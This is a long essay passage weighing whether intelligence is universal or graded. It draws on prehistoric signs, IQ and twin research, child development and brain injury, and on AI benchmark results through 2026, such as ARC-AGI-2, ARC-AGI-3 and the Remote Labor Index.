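The earliest tablets mostly recorded numbers by repeating the same mark, so almost any set of tallies would resemble them statistically. Nobody knows what any of the signs meant, but the carvers' choice of signs is better evidence of a shared system. They put crosses on tools, horses and mammoths but never on human figures, and they put dots on human figures and lions but never on tools.

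The carved rows became no richer in information over roughly 10,000 years, or about 400 generations. In Mesopotamia, the list of signs grew from 47 to 838 within a few centuries. About a thousand years after the first tablets, scribes were using the signs to record the sounds of Sumerian. Bentz and Dutkiewicz attribute these changes to a growing economy, which needed records of goods and trained scribes to keep them. There is no reason to think the scribes had better brains than the carvers.

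### Culture as a ratchet

If a change in people's circumstances could produce writing, changes in culture may also explain much of the gap between people and apes. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet. People copy techniques accurately enough to keep each improvement, so the next generation can build on it, whereas chimpanzees seldom build on each other's inventions.

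The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are much less impressive without inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian outback after living largely on nardoo, a fern that is harmful without careful preparation. The local Aboriginal people ate it safely because they had inherited a method of preparing it. Burke and Wills were presumably no less intelligent, but they didn't know the method and couldn't work it out in time.

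A group that copies its techniques more accurately can accumulate many more of them. Suppose a group invents one technique in each generation and forgets a tenth of those it already has. It will end up with about ten, because at that point it forgets one for every one it invents. If it forgets only a hundredth, it will end up with about a hundred.

Now suppose that techniques also lead to new techniques, as pottery led to kilns for metal. If they lead to new ones faster than the group forgets old ones, the number of techniques will keep growing. This threshold is sharp, but it is a property of the group, not of any individual brain. A group could cross it by teaching its children better or meeting its neighbours more often.

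Culture can't be the whole explanation, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home still doesn't learn to read or do algebra. Tomasello thinks the difference comes from people's ability to share goals and attention, which would fit toddlers' large lead over apes on social tasks. Corballis emphasizes the ability to communicate what one imagines more. He notes that Kanzi, a bonobo, reportedly understood about 3,000 spoken words but could hardly speak.

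Apes must lack more than speech, because researchers have taught them signs and given them keyboards, and they have still produced little that resembles a sentence. But copying, sharing attention and communicating all come in degrees. If these abilities set humans apart, individual minds could have improved gradually until their societies crossed a threshold.

### Deutsch's explanation of the delay

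Deutsch agrees that culture was crucial, but he thinks it depends on creativity. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he applies his view of learning to how people copy traditions. A child who watches someone make a spear has to guess which movements matter and what they are for. Deutsch thinks creativity first spread because it helped people acquire complicated traditions accurately, not because they used it to invent things.

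Deutsch describes most past societies as "static", meaning that their customs and taboos suppressed new ideas. An ambitious person in such a society would use creativity to work out exactly what other people expected, and then do it better than anyone else. Progress became fast and lasting only with the Enlightenment, when criticism became a tradition.

This explains how universal explainers could carve the same signs for 10,000 years. It also makes Deutsch's theory harder to test, because he can attribute any period without progress to a static society. And it suggests that creativity began gradually. If creativity helped people copy traditions, every slight improvement in guessing would have been useful, so many generations of our ancestors should have been able to guess some ideas and not others. Deutsch's theory requires one of those improvements to have turned a limited guesser into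 an unlimited one. That could have happened, but skulls and stone tools don't show when.

Both views allow that a baby from the German caves could become a physicist if she grew up today. They differ over a baby *Homo erectus* raised today. On the binary view, that child either could eventually understand quantum theory or could never explain anything. On the graded view, the child might learn to talk and count but never learn algebra.

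## What differences between people show

If the binary view is right, a physicist and someone who can't follow a bus timetable have the same repertoire, and the gap between them must come from speed, memory, knowledge or interest. Patel argued against this in his interview with Deutsch, using evidence about adult literacy, identical twins and brain size. Much of that evidence concerns IQ, and IQ tests are built around the general factor, g.

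### The general factor in people

Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern-matching. A correlation of 0 between two tests means that the scores are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that each score exactly predicts the other. The results might be:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.48
- vocabulary and patterns: 0.40
- arithmetic and patterns: 0.30

We now assume that the tests have only one thing in common, a hidden quantity called g. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for patterns fit all three correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that g explains, which is 64%, 36% and 25% for these tests. The average is 42%, close to the 40% typical of real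 tests.

Three tests are too few to check the assumption, because we can usually find loadings that fit their correlations. A fourth test makes a check possible. If its loading is 0.7, its correlations with the other three have to be 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35. Real tests come fairly close to this pattern, though psychologists usually add narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability.

But a good fit doesn't show that g is a single thing in the brain, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. If minds consisted of 1,000 separate small skills, each person would have or lack each one by luck. If every test used a random 400 of them, any two tests would share about 160. Scores on the two tests would then correlate at about 0.4, and one factor would explain about 40% of the variation in scores, even though no general ability existed.

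In *Twins reared apart do not exist*, the mathematician David Bessis similarly likens g to a health score extracted from many medical measurements. Such a score can be useful even though the body has no organ of health. g could instead be like a processor's clock speed, a definite property of the hardware, but we can't tell from the correlations which it is.

As with mice, a general factor reflects only differences between individuals, so if everyone shared a universal mechanism for thinking, it would have no effect on g. In Walker's podcast conversation *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*, the psychologist Steven Pinker warned Deutsch against the related mistake of treating IQ as a substance that Einstein had more of than other people, and then imagining still more of it being poured into a computer.

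### Adults who struggle to read

Patel told Deutsch that 21 to 24% of American adults were at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. He said this meant they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. But according to the official report on the 1992 survey, NCES's *Adult Literacy in America* (1993), many people at that level could total a deposit slip, although others could hardly answer anything. Among everyone at the lowest level, 62% had not finished high school, 19% had trouble seeing print, and a quarter were immigrants, some of whom may have just started learning English.

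The latest international figures are similar. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, 26% of adults aged 16 to 65 scored at or below Level 1 in literacy. People at Level 1 can find a fact on a page if the question points plainly to it. The 9% of adults below Level 1 can read single sentences and very short texts.

The share at or below Level 1 was 10% in Japan and 53% in Chile. NCES's *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) reports that the share in the United States rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. People's brains can't have changed that much in six years. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that individual Americans got worse at reading, either. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* explains that the 2023 survey, unlike the earlier ones, counted people who knew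 too little of the language to take part, and that ageing and migration also affect the totals.

Most adults with low skills can read, but slowly and unreliably. In the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*, they usually judged correctly whether a sentence made sense, but people at Level 1 took about six seconds per sentence, compared with about four for the best readers. Someone who has to work at every word has less attention left for the meaning of a paragraph, so reading a little less efficiently can lead to failure on a longer text.

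These results fit Deutsch's view better than Patel's, though they don't show that everyone could become a good reader. About two-thirds of adults with low skills were weak in both literacy and numeracy. A general difficulty with learning would produce this pattern, but so would poor schooling.

### Knowledge, interest and Mandarin

Deutsch replied that when a quarter of the population can't do something, the cause is "definitely not hardware". This is a weak argument, because short-sightedness is at least as common in many countries and is a physical fault in the eye.

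Deutsch had a better argument about motivation. Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, and nothing in his brain prevents him from learning it, but he will never want it enough to do the work. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Deutsch thinks people who can't read a driving licence could learn in the same way. He added that wanting to learn may not be enough, since a person also needs the right ideas to build on. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear instead of logic would have to learn much of a new culture before learning about quantum computers.

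Patel asked why people would choose badly paid jobs and low test scores. Deutsch replied that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes what Patel was trying to prove. If most jobs required Mandarin, Hall would end up in a menial job, and people might wrongly blame his brain. Similarly, a company with 5,000 doors labels them all in one language because its employees share a culture, not because their brains can read only that language.

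This explains why literate people get better jobs, but not why some people become literate and others don't after years in the same schools. Differences in interest can't fully explain that either, because interest depends partly on ability. A child who finds reading slow and tiring is likely to lose interest in it, so a small difference in efficiency at age six could look like a difference in interest by sixteen.

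Hall goes further, according to the podcast episode *Universality and IQ*, and argues that universality gives everyone an equal capacity to learn, so people differ only in their interest in what society happens to value. That doesn't follow, because universality concerns what people could eventually learn, not how fast they learn it. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* compares the mistake to thinking that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable.

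Deutsch told Patel that hardware could matter if a person has a brain defect or if a task uses up all of their memory or speed. He thinks the second case is rare. While he is talking, for example, he isn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano. But his example concerns stored knowledge, and people can hold only a few new things in mind at once. Anyone who has lost track of a long sum has reached that limit, so the second case may cover a good deal of ordinary thinking.

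### Identical twins raised apart

Patel's strongest evidence was that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ* gives an average correlation of 0.75 across studies, with a typical gap of 8 points between twins. Identical twins raised together differ by about 6 points, other siblings by 12 and strangers by 17.

If separated twins had nothing in common but their genes, the correlation between their IQs would equal the share of IQ variation that comes from genes. But they also shared a womb, and many shared a home for a while. In one British study that Bessis describes, a few pairs stayed together until they were seven, eight or nine. The adoptive families were often similar too.

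The best-known study, from Minnesota, separates these influences better than most. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Special Mental Abilities* (Bouchard, Segal and Lykken, 1990) describes 49 pairs of identical twins who were separated at an average age of about four months and reunited at about 30. Researchers still dispute what the study shows. In *A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart” IQ*, Joseph (2022) rejects the assumption that heredity alone explains why such twins are alike. Bouchard (2023) replies in *The Garden of Forking Paths* that the biases Joseph lists don't support his case.

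In 2025 Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant collected every published case they could find that gave both twins' IQs and details of their schooling. They scored each pair on differences in curriculum, teaching methods and years of school. Petrova (2025), in *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling*, gives the results:

| Twins' schooling | Pairs | Average IQ gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
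| Similar | 52 | 5.8 | 0.87 |
| Somewhat different | 25 | 12.1 | 0.80 |
| Very different | 10 | 15.1 | 0.56 |
| All pairs | 87 | 8.6 | 0.80 |

Twins with very different schooling were almost as far apart in IQ as strangers. This supports Deutsch's view of IQ. He once described it as "just knowledge of a certain type", according to sevensages's forum post *Contradictory statements made by two different professors*, which quotes a book by Sam Harris.

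But ten pairs are very few, and schooling may not have caused the whole gap. Frequent illness, for example, might have reduced a twin's schooling and also lowered their score in other ways. The correlation of 0.80 in the middle group also looks odd. If that group's scores had been as spread out as the general population's, a gap of 12.1 points would mean a correlation of about 0.5. The group's scores must have been unusually spread out, which makes the correlation a poor guide to how alike the twins were.

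The top row is awkward for Deutsch, because twins who grew up in separate homes but had similar schooling were as alike as twins who grew up together. He suggested to Patel that the likeness might come from how parents treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Parents might unknowingly respond to some detail of the child's appearance. Identical twins share that detail, so two sets of parents would treat them alike.

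This is possible and consistent with some other findings. *Genetics and Learning* puts the IQ correlation at about 0.6 for fraternal twins, who look less alike than identical twins, and at about zero for adopted children. But Deutsch couldn't name the detail or the treatment, so his explanation is easy to vary, which he considers a serious fault in a theory. Researchers could test it by comparing the IQs of unrelated people who look very alike.

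He made a much better point when he said that software can be genetic too, and that this doesn't make it unchangeable. Genes might give twins similar interests, which could lead them to similar books and friends. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* reports that separated twins' IQs become more alike as they grow up, and this would help explain why. So even a large genetic influence on IQ wouldn't show that some people's brains can't run the program.

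Estimates of genetic influence range from 50 to 80% of the variation, according to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, and are generally higher where more people have good schools and enough food. If every child had the same schooling, for example, none of the differences between them could come from schooling. But people with nearly identical genes can still differ greatly in IQ. *Genome-Wide DNA Methylation and Gene Expression Analyses of Monozygotic Twins* describes 17 pairs of identical twins, from a collection of 240, whose IQs differed by between 15 and 45 points.

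### Brain size

Patel also mentioned a correlation of about 0.3 between skull size and IQ. Squaring this gives the share of the variation that skull size would account for, about 9%. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that somebody could find one between an actor's films and outbreaks of bird flu. His warning is fair for searches through thousands of unrelated things, but people had a reason to expect this correlation before they measured it.

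The correlation is still little evidence about generality, because a larger brain might have more memory or work faster, and the binary view allows for both. Size is clearly not the main factor either. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, but in the OECD's 2023 survey women scored 3 points higher than men in literacy, 10 lower in numeracy and 2 lower in problem solving, on 500-point scales.

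### Children

Comparisons between adults can't show whether anyone has ever been partly general, but every adult was once a baby who couldn't explain anything. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Siegler showed children a balance with weights on pegs and asked which side would go down. The right method is to multiply the number of weights by their distance from the middle, so three weights on the fourth peg (3 × 4 = 12) outweigh five on the second (5 × 2 = 10). Most five-year-olds chose the side with more weights. Older children began to consider distance, at first only when the weights were equal. Most teenagers were still inconsistent when one side had more weights and the other had its weights farther from the middle.

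Siegler then let some five- and eight-year-olds, all of whom had been going by weight alone, watch what happened in the harder cases. Only the eight-year-olds improved. Siegler found that the younger children hadn't been noticing distance. Once he taught them to notice it, they learned from the same experience.

So the apparent limit on five-year-olds' reasoning was partly a lack of knowledge, as Deutsch would expect. But children can also hold more in mind as they grow, and different kinds of reasoning improve at different ages. Most three-year-olds can say that a boy is looking in the cupboard because he wants a biscuit. But if somebody moved the biscuits while he was out, they usually predict that he will look in the new place. By five, most children correctly predict that he will look in the cupboard. A three-year-old seems to be a limited explainer, who can explain what people do by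 what they want but not by what they wrongly believe.

A defender of the binary view could say that children are universal from birth and just haven't had certain ideas yet. In that case, a universal explainer can spend years unable to explain very simple things, and knowing that a mind is universal tells us little about what it can do now. The defender could instead say that children become universal during early childhood. Nobody has found an age at which children's reasoning improves suddenly in every subject, but a child could become universal long before their reasoning showed it.

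### Injury and disability

Brain damage can remove one ability and leave others almost untouched. In 1953 surgeons treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing part of his brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides. His IQ stayed above average, but he could hardly form any new memories of events. He still got better each day at tracing a star while looking in a mirror, without remembering that he had done it before.

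People can also lose some of their ability with language and still do arithmetic. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with severe brain damage who had trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The lion chased the man". The men could still do sums with brackets and sums in which the order of the numbers mattered. People with Williams syndrome, which comes from a missing piece of one chromosome, often speak fluently but find it very hard to copy a simple pattern with blocks.

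Deutsch accepts that some people have too much brain damage to learn to read a driving licence, and that treating them would mean repairing their hardware. He also told Patel that near the borderline between this group and everyone else "there's not that much difference". That is sensible as a claim about performance, but the binary view implies that people on either side of the borderline differ completely in repertoire.

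Computers show how both could be true. If an engineer removes a laptop's memory one chip at a time, the laptop can handle less and less, but its design is still universal. If the engineer instead disables every instruction that lets a program repeat steps, the laptop stops being universal at once, though it can still add. Molaison seems more like the first laptop, since he could reason well about whatever he could keep in mind. For most injuries, nobody knows which comparison is right, because nobody knows which parts of the brain universality would depend on.

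### What remains in practice

These tests measure what people can do now, in limited time and mostly without help, rather than their repertoire. People with the same repertoire could get very different scores. Pinker made a similar point about computers when Deutsch told him that his washing machine contains a universal one, replying that nobody should try to play video games on it.

Slow learning can also become a permanent limit, because a person's knowledge can level off just as a group's stock of techniques does. A student who learns 20 facts a week and forgets 1% of what she knows each week will level off at about 2,000 facts. A student who learns 10 a week and forgets 2% will level off at 500. He could study forever and never master a subject that requires knowing 1,000 facts at once. Notes would help only if he could find and use them quickly enough.

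With unlimited memory both students could know everything, so they may well have the same repertoire. But the second student will never pass the exam unaided, and a teacher deciding how to help him gains little from knowing that he could pass in principle. The binary view does give the teacher a reason not to treat a low score as proof that a pupil can never understand something, but the literacy and schooling figures give the same reason without any theory of universality.

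A better experiment would be to give slow learners good teaching, notes and as many years as they wanted, and check whether they kept improving. Steady progress, even if slow, would support a shared repertoire. Finding that some students stopped at the same point however they were taught would support the graded view, although Deutsch could say they had lost interest.

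## What controlled tests of AI systems show

AI companies can give their models close to unlimited teaching, which nobody can give a slow learner, and researchers can then test the models on unfamiliar problems. If the binary view is right, a model below the threshold should score near zero on truly new kinds of problem, however well it does on familiar ones. When a later model crosses the threshold, scores should jump on every such test at about the same time. If the graded view is right, models should earn partial scores that rise as they improve.

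In 2023, Ruthenis and a commenter on his post disagreed about whether language models had any fluid intelligence, the ability to solve problems that nothing has prepared one for. Ruthenis held that they had "zero fluid intelligence" but a great deal of crystallised intelligence, meaning knowledge and methods they had already learned. He pictured a model as a vast tree of ready-made methods with blanks to fill in. For example, a model can do sums with a variable called "vulpnftj", which it has probably never encountered, because it has learned a method with a blank for the variable's name. The commenter predicted that a good test would find a modest amount of fluid intelligence in language models, and that it would grow more or less continuously. Neither said how fast a continuous rise could be before it counted as a jump.

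### Strings longer than any in training

It is hard to know what is new to a model trained on much of the internet, so researchers can instead train small networks from scratch on data they choose. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, including Hutter and Legg, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. They used strings of up to 40 symbols for training and then tested the networks on strings of up to 500. A network that had learned the rule behind a task would keep answering correctly as the strings grew longer.

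The results depended heavily on the kind of memory a network had. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state of fixed size, could tell whether a long string had an even number of b's, a task that takes only two states. They couldn't reverse a long string, but a network with a stack could, and a network with a tape could also write a string out twice. So small additions did extend what the networks could learn, but in several steps rather than one. The right kind of memory wasn't always enough, since even the networks with a tape failed to learn to multiply long numbers.

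Transformers did surprisingly badly. On the longer strings, they were right only about half the time about whether the number of b's was even, no better than guessing. Since large language models are transformers, this looked like a serious weakness.

In 2023 some of the same researchers found that part of the trouble was how transformers number the positions in a string. A network trained only on positions up to 40 has not learned to handle position 400. When the researchers instead numbered positions during training with random increasing numbers from a much larger range, accuracy on longer strings rose by 12% on average. Models that write out their steps can also keep a running count, and a current model can write a line of Python that counts the b's in any string that fits in memory. The weakness was real, but it applied to networks that have to answer in one pass, and few people now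 use language models that way.

### Rules hidden in coloured grids

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, designed the ARC puzzles to test systems on problems they haven't practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle from the original set, the first grids contain green lines on a black background. The second grids are the same except that any area completely enclosed by a green line is yellow. Most people see the rule within a minute. A solver gets no credit for a grid that is nearly right.

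Language models did very badly on these puzzles for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

By the middle of 2024, a small team had already reached 34% with a language model that it trained on millions of artificial ARC puzzles and then trained a little more on each test puzzle. The break in scores therefore appears only when we look at OpenAI's models alone. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so its training covered the sort of rule it had to find.

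In 2025 Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in which several rules often interact. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that spring scored about 3%. If o3 had crossed a line into general intelligence in December, it should have done much better on such similar puzzles. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the low score as evidence that AGI wasn't close. Eighteen months later, the best model got nearly everything right. In this table, the December figure comes from IntuitionLabs, the February ones from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*, and the later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

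| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | Best entry in ARC Prize's contest | 24% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built around existing models | 54% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
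| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The systems aren't strictly comparable, because the contest allowed very little computing power and its best entry spent only 20 cents on each puzzle. Even so, the scores look much more like a steep climb than a sudden jump. Percentages also exaggerate the speed of change in the middle of the scale, because they can't go below 0 or above 100. We can instead count how many puzzles the best system solved for every 100 it failed. That number was about 3 in May 2025, 32 in November, 117 in December, 337 in February 2026, 826 in June and 2,281 in November. It more than doubled from each date to the next, so the improvement didn't all come in a single month.

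The average person scores about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. So a partial score can't by itself show that a system is partly general, unless most people are only partly general too.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goal. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to find out by experimenting what the actions do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, says the games require no language or outside knowledge, only very basic ideas of the kind people acquire early in life.

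ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people, who between them solved every game. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than a human baseline. At launch the best model scored 0.51%, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Chollet guessed that a model would master the benchmark in about a year, but one did so in less than six months.

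These scores come from ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
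| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

This is the closest result in the record to what Ruthenis expected: scores stayed near zero, then rose very rapidly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change". But several models scored in between, and the change began before the scores moved much. Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reposts ARC Prize's comment that Opus 4.8 interpreted the games as objects and systems, where the previous version had seen pictures. Opus 4.8 could also get through some early levels, so although it scored only 1.5%, it had already learned part of what a better player needs.

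The scoring rule also makes steady progress look sudden. At launch, ARC Prize squared a model's efficiency, so a model that took 100 actions on a level with a baseline of 10 was 10% efficient and scored only 1% for that level. If a model finished every level and its efficiency rose from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%, its score would rise from 1% to 4%, 16% and 64%.

This probably isn't the main explanation, though. ARC Prize expected models to solve games long before they could solve them as efficiently as people, but found a "more binary-like pattern". Once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so most of the lost points must have come from levels that the models never finished. Models seem to come to understand a particular game quite suddenly, as people often do. But a model can understand one game and not the next, so the number of games a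 model can understand could still rise gradually.

The results since July also look rather binary. ARC Prize gives ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 models or families of models. Six are above 95%, ten are at about 10% or less, and three are in between. Models with similar scores on the older puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 can score very differently on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%.

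Part of this gap comes from how ARC Prize ran the tests. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, far above their scores on the standard setup, so the list evidently mixes results from different setups. The games also require exploring, modelling, choosing a goal and planning, all at once. As with the boat that takes ten abilities to build, such a test can produce sharply different scores even if the models differ only by degrees.

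### The same model with different software

The software that connects a model to a game, known as a harness, greatly affects the score. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 percentage points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

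Astra's score also varied with effort within the standard harness, from 17.5% at low effort to 38.6% at medium and 62.7% at maximum. The same model can therefore get very different scores depending on how long it reasons and what it can keep in memory.

The jump from July to September is hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported that Sol did better than Claude Opus 5 when Sol could keep its reasoning. News reports that compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% were using scores from two different tests.

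Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema. It has the model write down a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and plan its moves inside the program. On the public games, Sol's score went from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to the model itself. (If Sol did badly on a game, it got another try at a higher effort setting, and the better score counted.)

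So the model could already do most of what the games required months before a high score appeared in the standard setup. This somewhat supports Ruthenis's warning that developers might not notice when a system becomes general. It also means that a score near zero is weak evidence that a model lacks fluid intelligence. But Schema supplies a method of inquiry that Sol didn't reliably follow by itself. On most definitions, someone who knows when to form a theory and test it has more general intelligence than someone who needs constant reminders.

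### Freelance work

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that Astra was a genuine advance. But he wrote that nobody yet knew how robust its abilities were, and he expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

The Remote Labor Index tests models on tasks of that kind. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including animations, architectural designs and video games. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and succeeds if human judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for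 Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Astra could thus master nearly every unfamiliar game but only about a fifth of the freelance projects. On the graded view, this makes it a partly general system. A defender of the binary view could say that Astra is fully general but lacks particular skills, such as judging whether an animation looks right. That reply is reasonable, because most people would also do badly on these projects. A good architect would probably fail at nearly all the animations, and few people could match professionals on 41% of such a varied set of projects.

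The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is steep, but an average over many projects tends to smooth out sudden changes in individual skills. Mowshowitz argues that the latest gain alone shows Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible. That is true of some projects, but the index also counts work as a failure if it falls just short of the professional's, so a model that improved from nearly good enough to good enough would get the same credit as one that had learned an entirely new kind of work.

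### Putting AGI on a scale

Some researchers have built degrees into their definitions of AGI. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, rank systems by how they compare with people:

- An emerging system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better.
- A competent one matches at least half of skilled adults.
- An expert one matches at least 90% of them, and a virtuoso 99%.
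- A superhuman one outperforms everyone.

"Levels of AGI" classes ChatGPT as an emerging AGI. Its table has one column for narrow systems and another for general ones, so it grades how well a system performs but treats generality as yes or no. Someone who thinks general intelligence is all or nothing could therefore use the table unchanged.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) grades generality on a 100-point scale. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5's scores were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

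Their measure of on-the-spot reasoning comes close to what Ruthenis meant by fluid intelligence. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 on it, and GPT-5 scored 7. So Ruthenis may have been nearly right about the models of 2023, while the commenter was right that later ones would improve. Scores from two models released more than two years apart can't show whether the improvement was continuous.

The total is harder to interpret than the separate scores. Someone like Henry Molaison, who could reason normally but hardly form new memories, might score about 90, but nobody would conclude that he was 90 percent general. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with a high total could still have a kind of amnesia. Their scale measures which abilities are present and how strong they are, and a supporter of the binary view can reply that the ability that matters is one of the ten, or something else.

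### How far a stock of methods can go

A high score on any of these tests might reflect a very large stock of learned methods. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private, so a model can't memorise the answers, but a new game can still combine familiar parts. If a model knows 50 game mechanics and each game uses four of them, there are 230,300 possible combinations, and the model could master them all without inventing a mechanic. The same applies to the puzzles. Ruthenis made this objection in advance, saying that success at a new game wouldn't prove much.

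Yet Astra did more than look up a method. In one game it invented its own shorthand for the moving parts and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When ARC Prize let it write code, it began the maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. In the adapted harness, Astra also needed less experience than people did, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

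Ruthenis could say that Astra was still filling in blanks, since its training must have included thousands of programs for mazes and patrols. But people also bring familiar ideas to a new game, and ARC Prize chose games that need only those. If combining known parts in new ways doesn't count as fluid intelligence, the human scores aren't evidence of it either. If it does count, language models have it, and had some of it before they could use it reliably.

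ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's success proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. A game's designers also already know everything there is to discover in it. Deutsch's universal explainer has to find explanations that nobody knows yet, which a test with an answer key can't check for.

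## What AI systems have done in mathematics and science

An open problem has no known answer, so solving one is better evidence of new thinking than winning a game. Deutsch made a similar distinction in 2022, when Patel asked him whether a program that had studied financial history could make a trillion dollars on the stock market without being an AGI. Deutsch answered that the value would lie in the owner's idea of how to search for trades, not in the program. Patel objected that programs like AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, start as almost blank networks and find their own moves. Deutsch accepted this for games but not for the economy, where he said most value comes from new ideas. His example was the smartphone, which somebody thought would be good to have when most people thought it wouldn't work. He said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

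In 2023 Ruthenis wrote that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs. He thought any system that could do original research would already be an AGI.

### The record of 2026

In mid-2025, AI's most celebrated result in mathematics was a gold-medal score in a contest for high-school students. By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within the previous six months. The ranking depends on how often papers mention each problem. Mathematicians had resolved fewer of the 100 from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year.

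This table lists some of the best-known results. The first two rows come from De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An AI disproves a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years |
| September | OpenAI releases a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for moving fluids |
| October | OpenAI releases full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems |
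| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude |
| Late November | AI systems prove that VP ≠ VNP |
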